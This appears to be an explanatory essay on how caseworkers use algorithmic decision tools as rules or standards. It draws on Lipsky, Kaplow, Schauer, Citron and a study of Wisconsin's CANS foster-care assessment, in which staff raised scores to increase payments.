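# How caseworkers turn algorithmic rules into professional standards: discretion, interpretation and gaming in public services

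## Frontline discretion, and the difference between a rule and a standard

Public agencies decide whether a family gets an apartment, how much money a foster parent receives, and whether a report of child abuse leads to an investigation. Political scientists use the term street-level bureaucrats for staff, such as caseworkers, police officers and judges, who deal directly with the public and decide how policy applies to individual people. Agencies have long tried to limit these workers' choices with forms, formulas, eligibility software and, more recently, scores computed from past records. A decision tool is any such device whose output is meant to guide or settle a decision about a person. Many agencies intend their tools to work as fixed rules, but researchers who study caseworkers often find them treating the tools more like advice from a colleague. Two bodies of theory help explain this,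 one from political science about why frontline staff have room to choose, and one from law about the kinds of instruction officials receive.

Two invented children, Ana and Ben, are in foster care, and an agency pays their foster parents a monthly allowance. Ana is thirteen and has diabetes. She has managed her own injections for years, and public insurance covers her supplies. Ben is nine and has no diagnosis. He has woken three or four times a night since leaving a violent home, and his foster mother has given up a morning shift to cope.

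Suppose the agency pays by a points table. Every family starts at $700 a month. A diagnosed chronic illness scores ten points, each regular medical appointment in the month scores two, and each point adds $20. Ana has a diagnosed chronic illness and two appointments, so she scores fourteen points and her foster parents receive $980. Ben scores nothing and his foster mother receives $700. Any caseworker who applies the table to these facts will reach the same figures.

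Suppose the agency scraps the table and pays "what the child's needs reasonably require". A caseworker who visits both homes might pay $750 for Ana and $1,000 for Ben, which looks like a better use of the money. But a colleague who regards broken nights as an ordinary part of raising children might pay only $800 for Ben, and Ben's foster mother would struggle to prove the colleague wrong.

### Why caseworkers have room to choose

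The political scientist Lipsky sketched the theory of frontline discretion in a conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), and developed it in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980; expanded edition 2010). Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among permissible decisions in a particular case. Lipsky's central claim was that workers with a lot of discretion effectively make policy. A legislature can create a programme, but what a citizen receives depends on the decisions of the worker handling the case, and together those decisions make up what the agency does.

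Lipsky gave three reasons why frontline workers keep their discretion. Some of the work is too complicated to script, since no police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Much of it also requires responding to individuals, and the public wants judges to consider the circumstances of an offence and teachers to notice the child. His third, less flattering reason was that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being, which helps to keep the welfare state legitimate in the eyes of both.

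Writing more rules does not reliably limit discretion. The welfare regulations of Lipsky's day were so extensive and changed so often that staff could enforce only some of them and had to choose which. Even a short, clear rule can fail if staff dislike it, as one did at the Boston Housing Authority. In December 1968 the authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, began to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees objected to sending people where they did not want to live, and they worried about the elderly white tenants of the better projects, whom they had traditionally favoured. They interpreted the exceptions generously and coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies. Files often went missing in the office, and staff located those of the people they wanted to help.

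Doctors at the Veterans Administration, the federal hospital system for former soldiers, did something similar for reasons most readers will like better. Their hospitals could not treat outpatients, except for care ahead of an expected admission, so the doctors classified patients who needed treatment but no bed as pre-admission cases. When the system permitted outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission group fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme. In both cases, staff put people into whichever official category produced the result they wanted. Lipsky's theory predicts this behaviour but is much less help in predicting whether the public will approve of it.

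Discretion alone would not produce regular patterns, which Lipsky traced to working conditions. Caseloads stay too heavy because demand for a free service grows with supply. He compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew enough drivers to restore the traffic jam. Goals also conflict. Child protection workers in Washington State, for example, had to counsel parents while advising judges on whether to remove their children. Success is hard to measure, and most clients cannot go elsewhere.

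People who work this way need shortcuts. An observer of one court found that it disposed of 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less, which is too little time to weigh a person's circumstances. Workers ration their time, sort clients by a few visible cues and lower their expectations of what the job can achieve. Lipsky thought most of them sincerely believe they are doing the best they can. Their shortcuts become the policy that people actually receive. Boston's schools at one point had 4,000 pupils in classes for children then labelled "retarded" and only 70 classified as emotionally disturbed, although specialists expected the two conditions to be about equally common. The city had special classes only for the first condition, and staff assigned children accordingly.

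Caseworkers face an underlying conflict that better staffing would ease but not remove. A caseworker owes Ben attention to his particular situation, but her agency must treat like cases alike and be able to explain to the next foster parent who asks why Ben's family got $300 more. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, presents this as a dilemma between deciding by rules and deciding by standards, and argues that it is more acute in street-level agencies than in any other part of government.

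Lipsky himself expected the theory to fit poorly where the working conditions it describes were absent, for instance in a small, stable city whose welfare office had enough staff and clear aims. A later paper, *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, objects that he left out senior managers. Drawing on a qualitative study, it argues that they too exercise significant discretion, and that their choices help create the confusion and scarcity that frontline staff then have to manage. This objection is important for decision tools because managers choose them.

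### When the content arrives

Lawyers have long argued about the difference between a rule, like the points table, and a standard, like the sentence about reasonable needs. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by whether the instruction gets its content before or after people act. His later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), illustrates this with pollution law. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a spill, which substances those are. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses the familiar example of speed limits. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule because the speed alone settles whether the driver broke the law. "No faster than is reasonable" is a standard because applying it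 requires someone to consider the traffic, the weather and the road.

Fixing the triggering facts in advance gives a rule its strength, but it also means that some cases will fall on the wrong side of the line. Korobkin imagines an ordinance against noise above 100 decibels after ten at night, and a man who plays his stereo at 99 decibels beside his neighbour's window. The ordinance is under-inclusive because it doesn't reach conduct that its purpose covers. It would be over-inclusive if it also caught harmless conduct. The foster-care table has both faults, since it pays extra for Ana, who needs little, and nothing extra for Ben.

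Kaplow warns against assuming that rules are crude and standards subtle, because precision is a separate matter. The agency could add a line for night waking, and another two hundred lines after that, and the table would still be a rule. How subtle a standard is in practice depends on the effort someone puts into applying it, and decision-makers have limited time. If offices are as overloaded as Lipsky describes, abolishing the table may not bring individual justice. A caseworker with eighty files and an instruction to pay what each child reasonably needs will probably develop a routine, say $50 for a diagnosis and $100 for a school exclusion. That routine is also a points table, but it is unwritten, so foster parents cannot read it.

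Many instructions fall somewhere between a rule and a standard. A presumption fixes a result that holds unless somebody shows good reason to depart from it. For example, the table amount stands unless the caseworker documents an exceptional need. A list of factors names the facts that count without fixing their weight. Korobkin cites a California court that listed six characteristics relevant to whether a business may use a contract to escape liability for its own negligence, but gave no formula for combining them. Instructions also change over time. If courts treat an early decision that an unheated apartment is not "habitable" as binding, that part of a vague standard has become a rule. In an agency, a supervisor's memo can have the same effect.

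The drift from rule to standard matters more for decision tools. Korobkin considers a rule that gives mothers custody after a divorce, but that judges apply only after reviewing everything about the family and finding no reason to set it aside. He classifies that law as a standard, whatever its wording. Kaplow describes the reverse, where everyone knows that a court applying a vague standard will rely on a particular government study, so the law already works much as a rule would. So to find out whether a tool operates as a rule, one has to watch how staff use it rather than rely on its manual.

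A professional standard gets its meaning from an occupation's training and shared norms, so "what the child's needs reasonably require" comes to mean what competent social workers would think the child requires. This can make a vague instruction much easier to apply. Korobkin notes that a manufacturer who must act in a "commercially reasonable" way can find out what others in the trade do, which may take less effort than learning a complicated rule. The benefit depends on members of the occupation agreeing about such things, and it goes mostly to them rather than to outsiders such as Ben's foster mother. Training does not make professionals neutral, either. Lipsky quotes the sociologist Julius Roth, who studied hospital emergency rooms and thought it safer to assume that professionals apply their culture's ordinary judgments of social worth unless the organisation discourages them.

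### What a rule costs

Kaplow's economic argument is that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so the better choice depends largely on how often the same kind of case comes up. Suppose a points table takes 500 hours to research and draft, and then half an hour per case. The reasonable-needs standard takes 50 hours to draft, and then two hours of visits and deliberation per case. For *n* cases, the table takes 500 + 0.5*n* hours and the standard takes 50 + 2*n*, so the totals are equal at 300 cases. A county with forty foster children should probably use the standard, while a state with thousands would save thousands of staff hours by using the table.

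That calculation assumes that caseworkers follow the table. Suppose instead that they fill it in but distrust the result, so they do the full two-hour assessment as well. The last column below shows the effect.

| Cases | Table, obeyed (hours) | Standard (hours) | Table plus full assessment (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 550 | 250 | 750 |
| 300 | 650 | 650 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,050 | 3,000 |

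More realistically, caseworkers reopen some cases and not others. If they reopen a quarter, the table saves an average of an hour per case and makes up for the time spent drafting it after 450 cases. If they reopen half, that takes 900 cases. If they reopen three-quarters, the table saves no time, so no caseload is large enough to justify drafting it. An agency that counts on a tool to save time therefore has a strong financial interest in caseworkers leaving the tool's output alone, whatever the agency thinks about fairness.

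The table's figures go out of date, and if each rewriting takes another 500 hours, the agency needs at least 333 cases between revisions to come out ahead. A standard, though, invites disputes. Korobkin describes experiments in which people read the facts of a lawsuit while playing the plaintiff or the defendant, and thought the facts favoured their own side. Foster parents and budget officers will presumably read "reasonably require" in their own favour too, and the hours they spend on appeals count against the standard. An agency drafting a table may also lack information. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), writing about regulation, point out that the regulated party often knows the cost of complying with a requirement when the regulator does not. In much the same way, Ben's foster mother knows about the mattress and the lost shift, and the agency does not.

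Kaplow himself limited how far his argument extends to welfare. Much of his case for rules is that people can easily look them up before they act, and so comply more often. Officials decide eligibility before anyone receives a benefit, so it matters less whether a rule's content was set in advance. The remaining advantage of rules is that they settle a whole class of cases at once, instead of leaving each to be argued afresh. This seems mostly right, although a family deciding whether to take in a foster child would still want to know beforehand how much they would receive.

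### When a rule is only a rule of thumb

The economic account leaves out what it takes to follow a rule, which the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Every rule has a purpose, and the table's is to match money to need. The table and its purpose usually point to the same result, so only the cases where they diverge reveal how a caseworker regards the table. If she sets it aside whenever she thinks another decision would serve its purpose better, then on Schauer's account she is using it only as a rule of thumb. It saves her time and may jog her memory, but it never gives her a reason to do anything she would not have done anyway. To treat the table as a rule, she must give it some weight even when it leads to a result that its purpose would not support.

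On this account, a caseworker treats the table as a standard if she decides by its purpose whenever the two conflict. If she pays Ben's foster mother $1,000 despite a score of zero, because matching money to need requires it, and would do the same in every similar case, she is applying the standard behind the table. But Schauer thought a rule could be presumptive rather than absolute. A caseworker who pays the table amount when the result is merely bad, and departs from it only when the result would be appalling, is still following a rule. So counting departures is not enough to tell the two caseworkers apart. One also needs to know how bad the table's result had to be before each caseworker departed from it.

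The best reason to apply a rule even where it gives the wrong answer is that caseworkers only have beliefs, not knowledge, about which cases those are. Suppose the table is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and caseworkers sincerely identify 25 exceptions, of which 8 are genuine. If they depart from the table in all 25, they correct 8 errors and introduce 17, so the total rises from 10 to 19. If all errors are equally bad, departures help only when more than half of the suspected exceptions are real. Whether caseworkers meet that threshold is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies by agency and tool.

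Schauer concluded from this kind of reasoning that an agency can reasonably want its staff to obey the table in every case, while a particular caseworker who is confident about the child in front of her can reasonably depart from it. He called this the asymmetry of authority. It is a deeper source of conflict than the differences of interest between managers and workers that Lipsky emphasised, and it would remain in an agency where caseloads were light and everyone meant well.

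### Two kinds of discretion

Lipsky's use of "discretion" blurs a distinction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew in the 1960s, in an argument about whether judges make law. Officials have discretion in a weak sense when the instructions they must apply call for judgment. Dworkin's example is a sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant may find it hard to tell who they are, but he can choose the wrong men. He has strong discretion if the order is to pick any five men he likes, because any choice would comply with the order, though he might still choose stupidly or out of spite. Dworkin also recognised a second weak sense, in which an official has discretion because nobody has authority to reverse the decision.

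A caseworker who must set an allowance at what the child reasonably needs has weak discretion. She must use judgment, but a foster parent can still sensibly tell her that she judged wrongly. She would have strong discretion if the agency gave her $2,000 a month to divide among her families however she pleased. Agencies rarely do this, so most arguments about frontline discretion concern people who have to answer a question correctly, even if reasonable colleagues would answer it differently.

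The Boston housing clerks fit neither description, because they were able to steer applicants but had no permission to do it. The same is true of any caseworker who quietly disregards a table that her agency meant as binding. She may be right about the child, and supervisors may never notice, but she has made a decision that the agency gave to somebody else. If the agency meant the table as a guide, she has weak discretion and is using it as intended. For real tools, such as the scored assessment that Wisconsin uses for children in foster care, it can be hard to establish whether the agency meant a binding rule or a guide.

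## How a policy becomes a tool that staff are meant to obey

It can be hard to establish what an agency intended a tool to do, because many people help build it and they may disagree about how much discretion a caseworker should have. Legislators rarely see the form that puts their law into practice, and the programmer who builds the form may know the law only from a summary.

### From a statute to a payment

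Suppose the foster-care allowance from the earlier example began with a statute requiring the agency to pay "what the child's needs reasonably require". Other people have to make six more choices before a caseworker can open Ben's file on a screen.

| Step | The choice | Who makes it | What it means for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Pay what the child reasonably needs | Legislators | His broken nights count as a need |
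| Criteria | "Need" means medical need | Policy staff | His broken nights stop counting |
| Form items | Ask about diagnosed illness and appointments | Form designers | The form has no space for night waking |
| Weights | Ten points for a diagnosis, two for each appointment | Policy and budget staff | He scores zero |
| Threshold | Pay no supplement below ten points | Senior managers | He would need five appointments a month |
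| Output | $700, plus $20 a point above the threshold rule | Programmers, often at a private company | The screen shows $700 |
| Consequence | Pay that amount unless a supervisor agrees to another | Local managers | His foster mother gets nothing extra |

The threshold, which the earlier table did not have, creates a cliff. A child with no diagnosis and four appointments a month scores eight points, which used to bring an extra $160 and now brings nothing. With a fifth appointment, the extra would be $200.

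Ben loses his money when policy staff decide that need means medical need, and nobody working on the later steps can restore it. Doubling every weight would still leave him with zero. His caseworker sees only the $700, so she can't tell whether legislators wanted to exclude children like him or a form designer never thought of them.

Real statutes go through much the same process. To qualify for US Social Security disability benefits, an adult must have a severe and long-lasting impairment that prevents "substantial gainful activity". The Social Security Administration turns this broadly worded standard into a rule by defining it as work that brings in more than a set amount (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Other parts of the test still call for judgment, such as whether the person could do some other job given their age, education and work experience.

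### What the tool computes

Eligibility software works out what the law already entitles a person to. If the facts are right and the program matches the law, a caseworker who departs from the result is wrong, so staff have the strongest reason to obey this kind of tool. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes such systems for public benefits in Colorado, Texas, California and Florida, where the software recommends a decision and an eligibility worker reviews and issues it.

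In a structured assessment, staff rate a person on a list of items and the points are added up. A caseworker might, for example, rate a child's sleep problems from zero to three. Because each rating is a judgment, two caseworkers can follow the instructions faithfully and reach different totals. If one rates a point lower on each of ten items, the totals differ by ten, which in the example above would be enough to decide whether a family gets a supplement.

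A statistical risk score is a forecast computed from past records. Suppose 20 of every 100 families with a certain score come back to the agency's attention within a year. A caseworker can believe that the family in front of her is one of the other 80 without contradicting the score, and the score doesn't determine what she should do. To make it binding, an agency has to add a rule about what staff must do at each score level.

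### What makes an output binding

A legal mandate is the most obvious way to bind staff. When the Netherlands moved most traffic offences out of criminal law in 1990, it fixed the fine for each level of speeding. Before then, a public prosecutor could reduce a fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) report in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that the new law did not allow such reductions. But a mandate may require staff to use a tool without requiring them to accept its result.

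Default settings can have a similar effect without prohibiting anything. Citron describes software for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, in states that generally cover ten sessions of a service but allow more in exceptional circumstances. When a provider bills for twelve sessions, the software pays for ten and nobody checks whether the exception applies. The provider can ask for a review, but has to know about the exception and think a review is worth the trouble.

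Designers can also leave an option out. In 2005 Florida required people to apply for benefits online and to choose their status from a menu. The menu had no entry for relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. Eligibility workers could not correct this because there was no other way to apply. New York's food-stamp software had a similar gap for some battered immigrants until a federal court ordered the city to fix it. US immigration officials removed the "release" recommendation from their detention software.

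Agencies often require staff to give reasons only when they reject a tool's result. If accepting a result takes one click and rejecting it takes a thirty-minute memo, a caseworker with eighty files who doubts a quarter of the results would need ten hours to reject them. Citron proposes that officials who hear appeals should instead have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision.

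Audits add to this pressure because an auditor who compares files with outputs will find every case where a caseworker departed from the tool, including the justified ones, but will miss the cases where a caseworker should have departed from it and didn't. Through its defaults and audits, a tool that the manual calls advisory can therefore constrain staff more than a mandatory tool whose inputs they control.

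### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis argued that computers were leaving frontline staff in some agencies with almost nothing to decide. Their main example is the Dutch student grant, which was once run by a street-level bureaucracy in Lipsky's sense. Officials judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department refused grants to students he saw arriving by car.

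Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. To automate one step, the agency had to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgment. By the early 1980s most officials were pressing a button to accept the computer's proposal. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and clerks typed in forms while the computer produced the decisions. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own details, and the agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which the remaining staff design and link the software, manage production, or answer questions and complaints. There was never an open debate about whether these changes were desirable.

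Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who design the software, who must define vague terms and decide how the steps fit together. The designers of the student system, for example, encoded the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis also saw gains, because an official's prejudices could no longer affect a grant. They cited research in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when expert systems supported the whole decision. In the same research, most errors occurred where the software supported only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They therefore suggested that the screen-level arrangement may be the worst of the three, even though some agencies keep a caseworker at the screen as a safeguard.

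Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, restated the theory after nearly two decades of further automation. By then, computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications and about 90 percent of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Discretion had spread to software developers who propose new links between agencies' databases and to analysts who search the data for patterns. Software also selected which cases reached a human, so tax officials saw mainly the returns flagged by fraud-risk rules. But Zouridis and colleagues accept that where the law is complex, frontline staff can still control what they enter into the system. They also limit the theory to large agencies that make routine decisions, and make no claims about social work.

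### Where discretion survived

In social work, too, some argued that managers had used procedures and computers to end professional judgment. Evans and Harris (2004), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, replied that more rules can give staff more discretion, because staff have to choose which rules apply, however detailed the rules are. If a person with mental health problems refuses to go into hospital, a social worker in England could treat this as a refusal of necessary treatment, under mental health law, or as a request for better services at home, under community care law.

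Official clarifications can make a policy harder to interpret. In 1997 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a local authority could consider its own resources when assessing a person's need for care. The Department of Health then told authorities not to use the judgment as an excuse for deciding on resources alone. A social worker who read both documents could reasonably emphasise either the judgment or the department's warning.

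Evans and Harris also cite research on community care that found large numbers of elderly people classified as "high need". The researchers suggested that tight eligibility criteria gave assessors a reason to rate people as dependent enough to get a service. The totals alone can't prove this, since tight criteria might also have discouraged people with lesser needs from applying. But we would expect such totals if staff controlled the ratings and managers only the cut-off.

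Evans and Harris regard the discretion that staff retain as a matter of degree. In their view, it may help clients, or it may let politicians avoid responsibility. For example, a government can publish strict-sounding criteria, leave the key term vague, and let frontline staff take the blame for refusing people.

Buffat (2015) reviewed the limited research on technology and frontline work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* and named the two positions. The curtailment thesis is that technology reduces or removes discretion, while the enablement thesis is that it gives frontline workers and citizens additional resources. For instance, a caseworker who can show her supervisor a high score has a new argument for a service she already wanted to provide.

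In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested the curtailment thesis on 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Inspectors who worked with more automation felt they had less discretion and applied rules more strictly, as the thesis predicts. Unexpectedly, they also took more account of other people's opinions, such as those of fellow inspectors. The loss of perceived discretion did not explain either change. The study covers only one occupation and measures perceived rather than actual discretion, but it suggests that the number of decisions staff have lost is a poor guide to how they will behave.

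### Programmers who change the policy

Designers' discretion would matter less if they reliably encoded what the law requires. Citron argues that programmers routinely alter policy when they translate it into code. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, and few programmers know welfare law. They may also prefer yes-or-no questions. Federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, but it provides six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still more. A programmer may be tempted to encode only the three-month limit.

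Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to handle Medicaid, food stamps and other welfare payments. State programmers wrote the policy into the system's decision tables, and a private company, EDS, built the software that applied them. By April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer on the basis of income and asset limits that appeared in no federal or state law. Another wrongly denied it to pregnant women. Some rules were too lenient, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who did less than the legal minimum of twenty hours of paid work a week.

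The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5 percent. Incorrect rules explain many of the errors but not all of them, and people who lost benefits could not easily tell whether the cause was a bad rule or a wrong fact. Programmers took a long time to correct some of the rules, and in the meantime eligibility workers entered fictitious data to get around them. Workers who did this to reach the lawful result were disobeying the software to follow the statute.

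Citron advises automating decisions where consistency matters more than discretion, and leaving decisions that call for standards to people. Warning signs against automation include legal wording that an official "may" do something, provisions that let people plead circumstances nobody could anticipate, and vague terms that require an official to weigh conflicting aims. She recognises that human judgment lets in prejudice, and that a prejudiced official would harm one group more consistently than a coding error would. As a remedy, she proposes software that lists the relevant factors and requires officials to record their reasons and the weight they gave each factor.

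An agency can get around this advice by rewriting the standard as a rule and then automating the rule, much as the Dutch did with student grants. Citron saw this danger and reports an account from Massachusetts in which information technology specialists dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

### Screens that shape the reasons

Software can also affect how staff reason about a case even when it accurately encodes an unchanged regulation. Talbert (2026) makes this argument in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* about the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which examiners must use when they first decide a claim for Social Security disability benefits. The tool takes them through the regulation's five steps in a series of screens and compiles their answers into a standard explanation. That explanation becomes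 the agency's official account of the decision, and judges rely on it if the claimant appeals.

The regulation has not changed, but the screens determine which lines of reasoning an examiner can easily record. If the law permits an argument that the screens have no place for, the argument will be missing from the file a judge reads. The judge will have no reason to ask about it, and the claimant can't challenge a finding that the examiner was never asked to make.

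Talbert's evidence is that, with version 9.0, the agency reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could no longer use Rule 204.00 to settle a claim, but left the regulation unchanged. Rule 204.00 is one of the numbered rules that combine a person's remaining physical ability with their age, education and work experience. The change shows that a software setting can control how examiners apply a regulation, but its stated aim was to prevent examiners from using the rule *inadvertently*, so it may only have stopped a mistake. Talbert also concedes that eCAT is a weaker example than the immigration software, because examiners can still reach either outcome.

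Examiners have some room to write in their own words. An archived Social Security Administration instruction directs them to a particular eCAT text box to explain how they considered "borderline age", which concerns claimants close to the next age category. Examiners are likely to consider an argument in every case where it might matter if it has its own box, but otherwise they have to think of it unprompted and find somewhere to put it.

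### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even when a policy is encoded perfectly, cases arise that its designers never considered. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, argue that an official can notice that such a case is new, think about what the policy is for, and work out how it should apply before she decides. Software, they argue, applies the rule it already has, and its designers can change that rule only after a decision, usually because somebody has complained.

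One example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photographs, the company allowed them, and its moderators then had to decide what counted as breastfeeding. Some pictures showed a baby who was not actually feeding, or an older child, an adult or an animal at the breast. The moderators could argue about each new kind of picture before ruling on it. The image-recognition software that Facebook later used classified such pictures based on its earlier training, and it could do so with high confidence even when a picture was unlike anything in that training.

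The contrast somewhat overstates what officials do. The hurried court in Lipsky's account was not refining its understanding of the law with each case, and a clerk who only types in forms has no authority to do so. Software has also changed since 2019. A large language model can reason about unfamiliar facts before it gives an answer, so the argument no longer covers every kind of program. It still applies to points tables, eligibility software and risk scores, because people fix their criteria or formulas before the case arrives.

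Ben's foster mother could complain about the $700, and a committee might add a question about sleep to next year's form, but his caseworker would still have to decide what to do about this month's payment.

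## A foster-care assessment used as a standard: the Wisconsin case

Caseworkers in Wisconsin rate each foster child on a long form at least every six months, and the state's software uses the ratings to calculate a payment. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, studied this process at a private non-profit agency that handles child welfare cases for the state in a metropolitan area. They concluded that the state expects staff to treat the form as a rule, but that staff treat it as a standard. Wisconsin publishes most of its scoring rules, and checking the conclusion against them shows that it holds for only some of what the caseworkers did.

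### Two years at the agency

State investigators look into reports of abuse or neglect. If they confirm one, they refer the family to the agency, whose staff arrange services, find foster homes and make recommendations to the court. Over two years Saxena sat in on 80 of the agency's team meetings. Twenty-five took place within the first 45 days of a case, when staff pooled what they knew about the family. The other 55 were hour-long reviews of how to get a child into a permanent home, held at about five, ten and fifteen months and then until the case closed. Staff work against a deadline, because under a 1997 federal law the state must move to end the parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the past 22 months in foster care.

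Saxena then interviewed 20 people: eight supervisors, six specialists in finding permanent homes, two case managers, two data specialists, a programme director and a clinical therapist. The researchers reasonably looked for experienced staff, because most case managers leave within two years, but as a result only two interviewees had the job of visiting families and carrying out the assessments. Much of the testimony about changed scores therefore comes from people who supervise or advise the staff who enter them.

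Saxena and Guha did not interview foster parents or state officials, count how often staff changed scores, or ask an independent assessor to rate the same children. Their study is therefore good evidence that certain practices existed and that staff had particular reasons for them, but it can't show how common each practice was. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier eight-month study of the same tools in the same child welfare system, at an agency with about 900 families and 1,300 children. Saxena and Guha worked on both studies, so the earlier one adds detail but is not independent confirmation.

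### How a shared vocabulary became a formula

The form is the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment, or CANS. Its 104 items fall into eight domains and cover topics such as anxiety, sleep, behaviour at school and family relationships. John Lyons wrote it to help the people around a child communicate. They would discuss the child, agree on what was wrong, and use the ratings to record that agreement and plan the child's care. According to Saxena and Guha, the form was not designed to measure a quantity or predict anything.

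Caseworkers rate each item from 0 to 3. For needs, the Wisconsin Administrative Code defines 0 as no evidence of the need and 1 as a history or a concern. Ratings of 2 and 3 are for needs that call for action.

In 2009 Wisconsin's legislature required a standard assessment that would help to match foster children with suitable homes. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Summary of proposed rule* explains that the department chose CANS, which 15 other states already used statewide, and customised it together with Lyons. Since February 2011 the state has fed the ratings into three formulas:

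- a mental health screen, which indicates whether the child should see a professional;
- a level of need, from 1/2 (a single category) up to 6, which staff compare with the level of the foster home, from 1 to 5;
- a supplemental payment to the foster parents.

Foster parents at higher levels have more training and experience. New Level 3 parents need 36 hours of training before a child arrives, and a Level 5 home has paid staff who stay awake overnight.

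CANS as Wisconsin uses it is a structured assessment with a points table. The state's formulas count ratings and check them against lists. They don't forecast anything, although Saxena and Guha describe the results as predictions. Most staff knew the form well from their training and did not think of it as an algorithm. Many of their frustrations came from the automated part, but this became clear only when the researchers asked about them.

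Some complaints were about the form itself. One consultant said it had no place to record who or what was triggering a child's behaviour. That is deliberate, since the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *CANS Desk Guide* (2023) describes CANS as "about the 'what,' not about the 'why.'" The therapist had no objection to CANS as a structured way to talk about families, but said that in practice staff mostly entered data into a computer and checked for improvement. Children often behave worse when therapy starts to reach an underlying trauma, so a worse score can be a sign that treatment is working.

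### From ratings to dollars

The invented points table had no item for Ben's broken nights, but CANS has one for sleep. Suppose that Ben lives in Wisconsin and his caseworker rates him 2 for sleep, anxiety and adjustment to trauma, and 0 or 1 for everything else.

The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Understanding the Uniform Foster Care Rate* (2026) sets the basic payment for a child of Ben's age at $495 a month in any home above Level 1. For the supplement, the software counts the items rated 2 or 3 and multiplies the total by a fixed dollar amount, according to the department's *Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS)* sheet for ages 5 to 21. Neither document gives that amount, so the figures here assume $20 an item, and that all of Ben's items count. His three items would then add $60.

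The state also adds $100 to the payment when a Level 3 or 4 home takes a child whose level of need is lower than the home's level, as the state's Medicaid director explains in a memo, Hanna (2024), *Children's Long-Term Support Program Funding Guidance for Children's Foster Care Services*. The level of need therefore affects the payment as well as the placement.

The department's *Child/Youth Assessed Level of Need* sets out the conditions for each level. A child reaches level 3 with a 2 or 3 on an emotional or behavioural item such as anxiety, plus a serious rating on an item from another list, such as a 2 for danger to others. If that child also has a 1 or higher for fire setting, the level is 4. The table shows how Ben's monthly payment changes when his caseworker changes one or two ratings.

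| Ben's ratings | Level of need | Level 2 home | Level 3 home | Level 4 home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, anxiety and trauma at 2 | 1/2 | $555 | $655 | $655 |
| Sleep lowered to 1 | 1/2 | $535 | $635 | $635 |
| Sleep back at 2, danger to others raised from 1 to 2 | 3 | $575 | $575 | $675 |
| Fire setting also raised from 0 to 1 | 4 | $575 | $575 | $575 |

Raising a rating usually increases the payment, but not always. If Ben lives in a Level 3 home, a 2 for danger to others earns his foster mother $20 but costs her the $100, because his level of need now matches the level of her home. She would lose money whenever such a change is worth less than $100. A caseworker who wanted to increase her payment would do better to raise his rating for behaviour at school, which has no effect on his level.

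The sheet's wording could also mean that the software adds up the ratings themselves, so that a 3 brings more money than a 2. Raising an item from 1 to 2 would then bring $40 instead of $20. Either way, a 1 brings no money, so the most important judgment is whether a problem is only a concern or already needs action.

If Ana has no other serious ratings and her caseworker rates her diabetes at 1 under medical needs, she is in the lowest category. A 2 puts her at level 4. A second 2, for the intensity of her treatment, raises her to level 5, the same level as a home with staff awake all night. The 2 for medical needs is defensible because the desk guide tells staff to count a need masked by an intervention that has to continue, such as Ana's insulin.

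### What the caseworkers did

Caseworkers and foster parents knew that the ratings determined the payment. According to Saxena and Guha, new caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise a payment without attracting attention.

One practice was to raise CANS scores in advance for needs that staff could foresee. A consultant described a child who went into "manic depression every year around the holiday season", when one of the foster parents had to quit work to provide full-time care. CANS normally covers the previous 30 days, so an autumn assessment would miss the crisis.

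Staff also raised scores to keep children in their current foster homes. The agency had too few good foster homes, and children who move repeatedly find it hard to form lasting relationships. When a foster family was struggling, staff saw a higher payment as the only way to keep the placement going.

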